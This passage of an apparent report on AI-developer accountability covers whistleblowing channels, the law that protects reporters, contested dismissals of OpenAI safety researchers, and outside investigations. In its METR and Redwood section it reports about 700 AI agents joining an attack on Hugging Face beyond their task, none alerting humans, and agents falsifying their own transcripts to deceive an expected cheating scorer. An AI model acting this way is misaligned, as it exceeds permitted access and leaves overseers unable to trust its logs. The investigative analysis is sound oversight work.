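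Anthropic's framework has stronger rules on who receives a report. Staff can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the framework, or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a report concerns the officer, staff must have the option of sending it to a board member. It would help to know which one, because the board has included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

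However, Anthropic's published policy is narrow. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes it as a route for reporting suspected breaches of the safety framework. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers breaches of law and other company rules. An employee worried about the false police tip might have had to use the internal policy, which outsiders can't read.

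At Meta, the main problem is who receives the reports. When the company answered the institute's 2026 survey, it was still writing its procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework. It said that staff would be able to report anonymously and that all reports would ultimately reach its governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer runs the work that many of the reports would be about, so Meta should at least exclude him from receiving reports about his own decisions.

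The companies have not given good reasons for keeping their whistleblowing policies private. In 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy "only applies to xAI employees", but that is true of most staff policies, including ones that other companies publish. Google had not explained its decision, according to another of the institute's grading sheets (Future of Life Institute (2025)). Security and trade secrets don't seem plausible reasons either, because a whistleblowing policy describes a procedure and contains no model weights or training methods.

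None of the five publishes statistics on how its channel performs, and the institute gave every developer zero for this. Such figures are common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

### What the law protects

California protects employees who report a developer's broken safety promises more broadly than SB 53's narrow whistleblower provisions do. Staff whose jobs fall outside those provisions can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Kodama and Chen point out that this law protects any employee in California who reasonably believes the company has broken a statute and tells the government or a suitable person inside the company. Since SB 53 forbids large developers to break their own frameworks or lie about doing so, an engineer in San Francisco who reported either violation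 to the Attorney General would probably be protected, whatever their job.

SB 53 bans retaliation against the employees it covers and any contract that stops them from reporting to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. They can report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

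SB 53 also sets requirements for the internal channel. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to three of them: monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a yearly notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do all three without saying so in the policy. AIWI also noted that OpenAI appears to open its anonymous line to all staff for these reports, which is more than the law requires.

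SB 53 protects far fewer people than might know about a violation. It applies to employees, so it probably excludes most of the 50,000 contractors and others who had access to Anthropic's models without bioweapon filters. It also does not protect someone who goes straight to a journalist, so a newspaper may have heard nothing because staff could not safely report to it.

The EU's whistleblowing directive protects current staff as well as former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help somebody report. Since August 2026 it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, if their contracts fall under EU law. Staff can report to the European AI Office through an online tool that lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are.

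The directive sometimes also protects people who go public. OpenAI's appendix for the EU lists the main circumstances: the company or authority did not act in time, the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers every year of their protections.

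### Dangers that break no law

Employees may have the least protection when the conduct that worries them is legal. A developer can openly weaken its safety framework without breaking the law. It can also release a model whose safeguards its own staff consider poor, as long as it keeps its promises and breaks no other law. SB 53 protects warnings about lawful conduct, but only if the danger meets the law's strict definition of a catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks a new feature will harm a few vulnerable users may not be protected.

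Employees' legal protection depends heavily on where they work. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if the employer has broken no law. This could matter at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Ireland also counts endangering health and safety as a wrong that staff can report, according to OpenAI's appendix for that country.

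The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would narrow the gap in the United States. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026. Anyone advising a potential whistleblower should check whether that has changed.

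Staff who follow their employer's advice to report internally first may also give up some protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law with strong remedies against retaliation, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI cites research which found that in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases that employees brought under federal whistleblower laws, the employee had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous, because most people try it first. About three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021 had done so.

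### Who exposes fraud at ordinary companies

Researchers know much more about whistleblowing over fraud than over AI safety. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry-specific regulators were also important. An outsider who relies only on the official watchdogs would therefore miss many cases.

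In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Money seems to have made employees more willing to take this risk. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

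The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how often employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. It also concerns conduct that was plainly illegal if the allegations were true. Safety staff at an AI developer often have less to gain from speaking up, because SB 53 offers them no reward and many own shares that would lose value if a report seriously damaged the company. But their skills are in high demand, so losing one job may harm them less than it would harm an accountant in a small town.

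### Why more internal reports can be a good sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid less in them. The study used nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, supplied by the hotline provider NAVEX, and adjusted for differences such as company size. The result is evidence against the assumption, which managers may hold, that a busy hotline means a badly run company.

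The effect on lawsuits was modest. In a 2018 summary of the research for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch linked an increase in hotline use of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ from one another) to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

The hotline may not have caused the improvement, since companies whose staff trust them enough to report may also be better managed in other ways. This matters less to an outsider judging a company than to a manager deciding whether to buy a hotline, because the volume of reports can be a useful sign either way. A bigger problem is that most hotline reports concern personnel matters such as harassment. Nobody appears to have shown that the same relationship holds for reports about AI safety, and there are too few frontier developers for a similar study.

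### Reading hotline statistics

Consider three invented developers, each with 2,000 employees, that publish figures for the same year:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Cases closed by year-end | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Share of closed cases upheld | None closed | 16 of 36 (44%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Median time to close | None closed | 30 days | 35 days |
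| Named reporters who left within a year | None | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Company A should probably worry an outsider most, even though its record of zero reports looks the cleanest. NAVEX has recently published a median of about 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year among its customers, which would be 30 for a company of this size. Even a company with no serious violations should receive some mistaken complaints. A total of zero suggests that staff don't know about the channel, don't trust it, or use another one that the company left out of its count.

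The same reasoning works for safety reports alone, although they are rarer. Suppose that a trusted channel at a company of this size would receive four a year on average and a distrusted one only 0.4. If reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving none is:

e^(−average number of reports)

The chance of a year without safety reports is then 1.8% if staff trust the channel and 67% if they distrust it. After such a year, an outsider who initially thought distrust was 50% likely should be about 97% confident of it. At a company with 100 employees and the same rates per person, a year without reports would raise that confidence only to 54%. Small developers should therefore publish combined totals for several years, which would also make it harder to identify the people who reported.

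Companies B and C received the same number of reports but handled them very differently. C's median of 35 days, close to B's 30, covers only the 12 cases that C closed. The other 28 were still open, so the typical case may have taken far longer. C may also have closed the easier cases first. An outsider should ask how many cases are open and how long each has been open.

C upheld only one of its 12 closed cases. Its staff might have made many weak complaints, or its investigators might have been reluctant to find against colleagues. The departures make the second explanation more likely, though some of those nine people may have been planning to leave anyway. B's 44% is close to the rate NAVEX reports for its customers. A rate near 100% would not be better, because it could mean that staff report only when they have proof, and with a good channel they should also report problems they only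 suspect.

B could still have a problem that its figures don't show if all 40 reports were about expenses and harassment. The company should count AI safety reports separately and give the number of reports that accused senior staff, the number it upheld and what it changed as a result. It should also define "upheld", since a review like OpenAI's can end without a decision on who was right.

Large developers subject to SB 53 should already have much of this information, because they must share employees' reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Anthropic has separately promised its board a similar update. An investor or a large customer could ask any of these developers for the yearly totals without asking for names.

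## Judging staff discipline when the facts are confidential

A dismissal is easy to confirm, because the person has left and can usually say so. It proves that the company imposed a sanction, but not that the person broke a rule or that the company would have dismissed anyone else for the same conduct. The evidence on both points is usually in a personnel file, which the company has a good privacy reason not to publish.

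### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack at OpenAI's request. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

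The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra, a new OpenAI model, to the news site The Information. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

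The next day, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the fired researchers violated "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not identify the policies or describe the conduct.

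The researchers each gave a different reason for their dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.
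- Balesni said he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organizations. In the letter, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the firings to METR. This does not necessarily contradict Korbak's account. He may have had permission to talk to METR but shared something he shouldn't have, or used a channel that OpenAI didn't allow. METR has its own copies of whatever he sent, so it could confirm or dispute part of this without OpenAI's help, unless a confidentiality agreement stops it.

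More details came out on October 22. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. It had started looking for a leak after a September article about Astra.

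OpenAI had good reason to investigate. The design of an unreleased model is a valuable trade secret, and Free Press Journal reports that the authorities had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to rule out a leak and just as hard for the researchers to prove their innocence, but many people use them simply for privacy. Some of the contact may also have been authorized work. EconoTimes notes that Greenblatt has been chief scientist at Redwood Research, which tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system with METR that summer.

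### Whether OpenAI applied its rules evenly

Suppose the three researchers did break a rule about approved apps, but many of their colleagues break it too and keep their jobs. OpenAI could then truthfully say that the researchers violated a clear policy, and the researchers could still be right that they lost their jobs because of their safety work. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need to know both whether the researchers broke the rule and what happened to other people who did.

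Suppose 100 employees at a developer use an unapproved app for work, and five of them deal closely with outside safety groups. The company dismisses three people, all from those five. If it had chosen three of the 100 at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 16,000. The company might still have a good explanation, such as that only those three had discussed unreleased models on the app. Outsiders therefore need to compare people who shared similar information in similar ways.

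The public record contains only a few cases to compare. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. This suggests that OpenAI was already strict about such sharing, which supports its account a little. But Aschenbrenner had also criticized the company's security, so his firing is about equally consistent with a strict rule and with a rule that OpenAI uses against critics. According to Wired, OpenAI fired another employee in early 2026 for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. That case is a better comparison because nobody appears to have described the employee as a safety critic, though trading on secrets is plainly worse than discussing research.

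Other contested dismissals are even less informative. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. KFGO reported that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines told staff it had fired its co-founder Barret Zoph for "unethical conduct", while OpenAI, which was hiring him, told its own staff that he had been fired two days after saying he might leave. A vague accusation of misconduct is easy to make and hard to disprove, so it should barely change an outsider's opinion of the person or of the company's discipline.

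The table lists the evidence that would do most to settle the October dispute.

| Evidence | What is public | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | OpenAI calls its policies clear but has not quoted them | The text in force at the time, including which apps staff could use and what they could share with METR |
| Earlier practice | Korbak says talking to METR was his job | Managers' instructions, and how colleagues contacted the same outsiders |
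| Comparable cases | A few dismissals, mostly disputed | Every case under the same rule over several years, with the sanction |
| An independent investigator | OpenAI's own security staff asked for the phones | A review by somebody who does not report to management |
| A right of reply | Security staff met the three in September; Korbak says he got his reason only orally | Written allegations, and replies dated before the decision |
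| A tribunal's finding | None appears to exist as of early December | A published decision after both sides have given evidence |

Wang's case should be the easiest to check. If she asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a dated request, and the mail system's logs may show whether she opened anything afterwards. Someone could check both records without learning how a model works. Korbak's and Balesni's cases depend on what they shared, so the person checking would probably need to see confidential material.

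A retaliation lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce some of these records, unless it ended in a settlement or private arbitration.

### WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's removal

OpenAI has used an outside investigator in a personnel dispute before, and the public learned little from the investigation. On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, OpenAI agreed to bring him back under a largely new board. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

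Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the removal, which made them more independent than the directors who had. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had deceived the previous board would have called that deal into question. OpenAI was also WilmerHale's client.

In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's removal. According to the summary, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances, and found that the board had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

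The summary did not answer the obvious question of whether Altman had misled the board. Its conclusion that his conduct did not mandate removal leaves open whether the board had good reason to dismiss him, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. OpenAI released neither the evidence nor a list of the allegations that WilmerHale had examined. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the firm had briefed Taylor and Summers orally and had not written a report. If so, OpenAI has no full version to release later.

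Some of the missing allegations later became public. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account is compatible with WilmerHale's wording, because a director can distrust someone's statements about safety without thinking a product is unsafe. But few readers of the summary would have guessed that any of the allegations concerned safety.

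In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some second-hand claims with the people involved. His testimony made the board's concerns look more serious but some of its evidence look weaker. A proper report could have identified which allegations were well supported.

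Companies can publish much more than this about senior people's conduct, despite confidentiality. In 2017, Wells Fargo's independent directors released a report of about 110 pages on how the bank's staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. It named the executives responsible, described what they had known, and announced that the bank was taking back another $75 million in pay from two of them. The bank had already paid large fines and lost its chief executive, so it had less left to hide.

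### How US universities investigate their own researchers

Universities that accept federal research money also investigate their own staff, but a federal office reviews the result. In research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), misconduct means fabricating data, falsifying it or plagiarizing, and excludes honest mistakes and differences of opinion. The university has to show that the researcher more likely than not committed misconduct, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

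When an allegation looks credible, the university opens an inquiry to decide whether there is enough evidence for a full investigation. It has to secure the relevant notebooks and data before or when it tells the accused researcher, so that nobody can alter them. If it investigates, it gives the researcher the draft report and has to consider any comments. It then sends the final report and evidence to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the federal health department.

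ORI checks whether the record supports the conclusion and decides whether to make a finding of its own. The researcher can accept ORI's finding or contest it before an administrative law judge. ORI publishes its findings with the researcher's name, the falsified work and the penalty, which may be supervision or a ban of several years on receiving federal funds.

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) usually makes around ten findings of misconduct a year, which is very few given that NIH says it supports more than 300,000 researchers. In a 2009 review of surveys, Daniele Fanelli found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. If the same were true of NIH's researchers, about 6,000 would have done so at some point. At ten a year, ORI would make 300 findings over a 30-year career, or one for every 20 of those people. The comparison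 is rough because the surveys covered other countries and some of the conduct would not meet the federal definition.

Critics say universities have a strong incentive to find nothing, since a finding of misconduct can cost them grants and embarrass well-known professors. Cases often take years. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) has no subpoena power and depends heavily on the university's file, so it may not notice that the university never interviewed a witness. When ORI makes no finding, the public usually hears nothing and cannot tell whether the researcher was innocent or the investigation was poor.

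People accused of misconduct also complain that the same university investigates and judges them. In 1994, the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found that the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data. A federal appeals panel cleared her of every charge in 1996, ten years after the dispute began. Outsiders should therefore be careful about relying on a finding that the accused is still contesting, even if an outside body made it.

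AI developers could copy the procedure without naming anyone publicly. It gives the accused a written allegation, a chance to correct the draft and a reviewer who does not work for the employer. OpenAI has not said whether the three researchers got the first two, and their cases appear to have had no outside review.

The National Science Foundation, another federal funder, offers a better model for publication. Its inspector general posts short memos on closed cases with the names removed, including some cases where it found no misconduct. Readers can see what kinds of allegation the office dismissed, which ORI's list of proven cases leaves out.

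### What police monitors find in closed files

Under a 1994 law, the US Department of Justice can sue a police department over a pattern of unconstitutional conduct. Many cities have settled by agreeing to reforms that a judge supervises. The judge usually appoints a monitor, who gets access to internal affairs files that the public often can't see.

Monitors typically read a sample of closed misconduct cases. They check whether investigators interviewed the available witnesses, looked for video and explained why they believed one person over another, and whether the punishment followed the department's own guidelines. They then publish how often the department met each requirement, generally without naming officers. This lets the public learn whether the department investigates properly without seeing any officer's file.

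A fairly small random sample can reveal a common problem. If the department mishandled 10% of its cases, a monitor who reads 29 files has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled case. An AI developer might have only a few dozen serious staff cases a year, so a reviewer could read them all.

But closed files don't include complaints that nobody recorded. Under its agreement, Los Angeles ran undercover tests for this problem, in which people tried to file complaints and noted whether officers discouraged them. A reviewer at an AI developer could similarly submit test reports through the internal channel, or compare the list of discipline cases with security alerts and sudden departures.

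A police department can satisfy a monitor for a long time and still handle an important case badly, as happened in Oakland. The city's police had been under outside oversight since 2003 and were in what was supposed to be the final stage when, in January 2023, an outside law firm found that the department had mishandled investigations into two incidents involving one sergeant. He had been in a hit-and-run with a parked car and had later fired his gun in a lift at police headquarters. The mayor fired the police chief, although a hearing officer later sided with the chief.

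Monitoring has also cost cities millions of dollars over many years, and critics point out that monitors earn more if they keep finding problems. A reviewer whom an AI developer could replace at will would have an incentive to find fewer. A police monitor reports to a judge, who can order a reluctant department to hand over files, but a reviewer hired by a developer has only the powers in the contract.

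### Publishing discipline without names

A developer could publish much of the evidence an outsider needs without identifying anyone. For years the FBI has sent its staff anonymized summaries of misconduct cases with the penalty for each, and CNN obtained some of them in 2011. In 2018, Google told employees, without naming anyone, that it had fired 48 people for sexual harassment in two years, including 13 senior managers, and had given none of them an exit package. Google wrote this in response to a damaging newspaper report, and nobody outside the company checked the figures.

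The most useful format is a table of sanctions for each rule. The figures below cover three years at an invented developer and count only cases where the company decided that somebody had broken the rule.

| Rule broken | Cases | No formal sanction | Written warning | Lost pay or access | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing confidential information | 24 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Skipping a required safety review | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
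| Changing a live product without approval | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

This company seems to take leaks more seriously than skipped safety reviews. It imposed formal sanctions for 15 of the 24 leaks (63%) but only 2 of the 12 skipped reviews (17%). If it treated both alike, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But the leaks may have done more harm, or the people who skipped reviews may have been following a manager's orders. An investor could ask the company what explains the gap.

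The absence of dismissals for skipped reviews is much weaker evidence. The company dismissed people in one-eighth of the leak cases, and at that rate it would have a 20% chance of dismissing nobody in 12 cases.

A table cannot show whether the company treated similar cases alike, so it should come with short case summaries. One might read: "An employee sent details of an unreleased model to an outside researcher through an unapproved app. The employee had completed training on the rule and replied in writing before the decision. We dismissed the employee. In two similar cases we dismissed one person and warned the other, who had reported the mistake." This summary omits the name, team, date and model, but covers the rule, the right of reply and the comparable cases. Separate columns in the table for managers and executives would also help, if there are enough cases.

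Small numbers are the main threat to privacy. If a company reports seven cases in total, five of which ended in warnings, and leaves the number of dismissals blank, anyone can subtract to find that there were two. The company has to combine categories or years instead of hiding a single figure. Colleagues may still recognize an unusual case, so the company should sometimes delay publishing it or leave it out. If it leaves cases out, it should say how many and let the outside checker see them.

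Someone checking a company's confidential discipline records needs more than the company's list of cases, because the company could leave out an embarrassing case, call a dismissal a resignation, or record a serious violation under a minor rule. The checker should therefore start from payroll and access records, pick out people who left suddenly or lost access, and find out why. They should also read the files behind the listed cases and compare how the company treated its critics with how it treated other staff who broke the same rule. Their signed statement should give the number of files they read and list any they could not see and the errors they found.

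Anonymity would do little to protect Korbak, Balesni and Wang, since any summary of their cases would be recognizable and they have already discussed the dismissals publicly. They could instead give OpenAI written permission to release the allegations against them and their replies, with model details and other people's names removed. OpenAI could then no longer cite their privacy as a reason for withholding this material. If they refused permission, their account would deserve somewhat less weight.

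## Reading the terms of an outside investigation

An outside investigator who depends on a company's permission can examine only what the company agrees to show. The terms of that agreement largely determine what the findings can prove, so they are worth reading first. OpenAI never published the list of allegations that WilmerHale examined in its review of Sam Altman, so readers had to guess what the firm's conclusion covered. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI models under control, published most of their terms when they reported on the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026.

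### Seven questions about the agents and none about the staff

Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that they reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and spent six days at its offices between then and August 16. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

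- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the design of ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, contribute to their misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the last one. That question is fair because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But including it also encourages the investigators to put some of the blame on the test.

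None of the questions concerns OpenAI's staff. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13. That period includes June 27, when the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue, but judging their decision was outside the investigation's scope.

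The report therefore describes the violation but contains almost no evidence about enforcement. METR and Redwood's agreement did not cover whether OpenAI had carried out its remedies, so a customer cannot learn from them whether staff now pause runs after serious alerts, as OpenAI has told staff to do.

The agreement also didn't cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Nine days after the report came out, Reuters revealed the takeover of the German wiki. Nothing suggests that OpenAI drew up the terms to hide the takeover, but anyone who had read the report as a survey of OpenAI's incidents would have been badly misled.

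### What the investigation added to the public record

The investigators found out a great deal about the questions they could ask. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. As the attack picked up speed, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

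Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did.

The finding that matters most to other outsiders is that the agents developed ways to falsify their own transcripts. They did so because they believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. In one test, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. All the examples they found were small experiments, though they could not rule out subtler falsification.

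In its own report of the same day, OpenAI said the tampering it saw left its main logs unchanged. That may still be accurate, because the agents falsified outputs before the system recorded them and apparently never managed to edit the record afterwards. But a log containing false outputs is still misleading, so a regulator who obtains transcripts should also ask for records from systems the agents could not reach, such as network logs kept elsewhere.

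The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. Publishing the two documents together does not mean that the outside team verified the company's account.

### Three visits and how the evidence changed

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and their evidence improved greatly each time.

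| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of the break-in |
| August 5 and 6 | The same 285 or so | The same searches |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 in total | The earlier set, plus ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the main message board |

After the second visit, the investigators estimated that they had seen less than half of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and put the share at about 30%. OpenAI deserves credit for then assembling the larger set, because it had at first accepted the investigators' offer to publish with a description of the gap.

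The method of selecting transcripts mattered as much as the number. If a company picks transcripts because they contain signs of a break-in, nearly all of them will involve the break-in, so nobody can use them to estimate how many agents joined. The larger set included agents that had used the message board whether or not they attacked anyone, so its figure of 700 out of 1,200 helps estimate how many joined. The three investigators also learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. If they had published after the first visit, their report would have lacked one of its most important findings.

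To test how complete the larger set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and the likely author of another six. If those matches are right, we can be 95% confident that agents missing from the set wrote no more than about 5% of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators think they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Few companies' own incident reports include a test like this.

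The investigators had no access to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution may have been sensible, but it prevented the kind of experiment that led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation of the break-in by Mythos 5. METR and Redwood could only read what OpenAI's model had written. They classified 97 of 100 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but could not test whether those agents would have attacked anyway.

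Because transcripts from after July 13 were out of scope, the investigators could not check whether agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, according to a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, agents had gained enough control over the system that hosted the board to make deleting or editing messages fairly feasible. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy.

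### Using OpenAI's models to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The three investigators could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

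Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents made errors that nobody caught for some time. The agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which probably made some of the deception look more innocent than it was. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. A person can check the transcript when an analysis agent reports a falsified output, but when it reports that agents hardly ever tried to deceive humans, the reader has to trust that it would have recognized deception. An early search for deception missed the falsified outputs, and a later search aimed at tampering still missed some cases. The figure of 96 is therefore best read as a minimum, and the finding that agents rarely tried to evade humans as tentative.

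Using a different developer's model for part of the analysis would have helped, because unrelated models are less likely to miss the same things. OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor's servers. Running a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, though the model would probably have been less capable.

OpenAI paid the investigators no fee. It gave them free credits for its models, of which they estimate they used about $400,000 worth, and raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The credits were less of a temptation than cash because the investigators spent them on this work. But the investigation would have covered much less without them, so OpenAI's support helped determine how much of its own evidence outsiders could analyse.

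### What a redaction statement covers

Redaction means removing material before publication, usually at the company's request. METR and Redwood were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The report therefore opens with a redaction summary statement, which says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

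This promise is useful because it means the authors knew of no important gap that they had failed to mention. But OpenAI did remove material from the report, and the text marks where. OpenAI withheld some context on how the main model was trained and used, and details of how the agents' machines reset themselves. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the authors had to paraphrase others.

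The statement does not cover evidence that the investigators never received from OpenAI, or changes in wording. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and Wijk and colleagues say they edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. The order of the findings may influence a journalist on deadline more than a missing number on page 20.

Someone also has to decide which redactions are important. METR called this "a subjective judgment call" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier exercise with several companies, and added that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without triggering a warning to readers. METR had also offered participants a "silent exit option". If companies can withdraw without the public finding out, those that remain will tend to have less to hide.

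A report with no redactions is not necessarily the most informative, as METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 illustrates.

| METR's report | What METR could see | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August 26 | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board and nine researchers | Redact non-public information | Material marked in the text |
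| Anthropic's section on misalignment risk, October 20 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any of it | Nothing |
| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 5 | A private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

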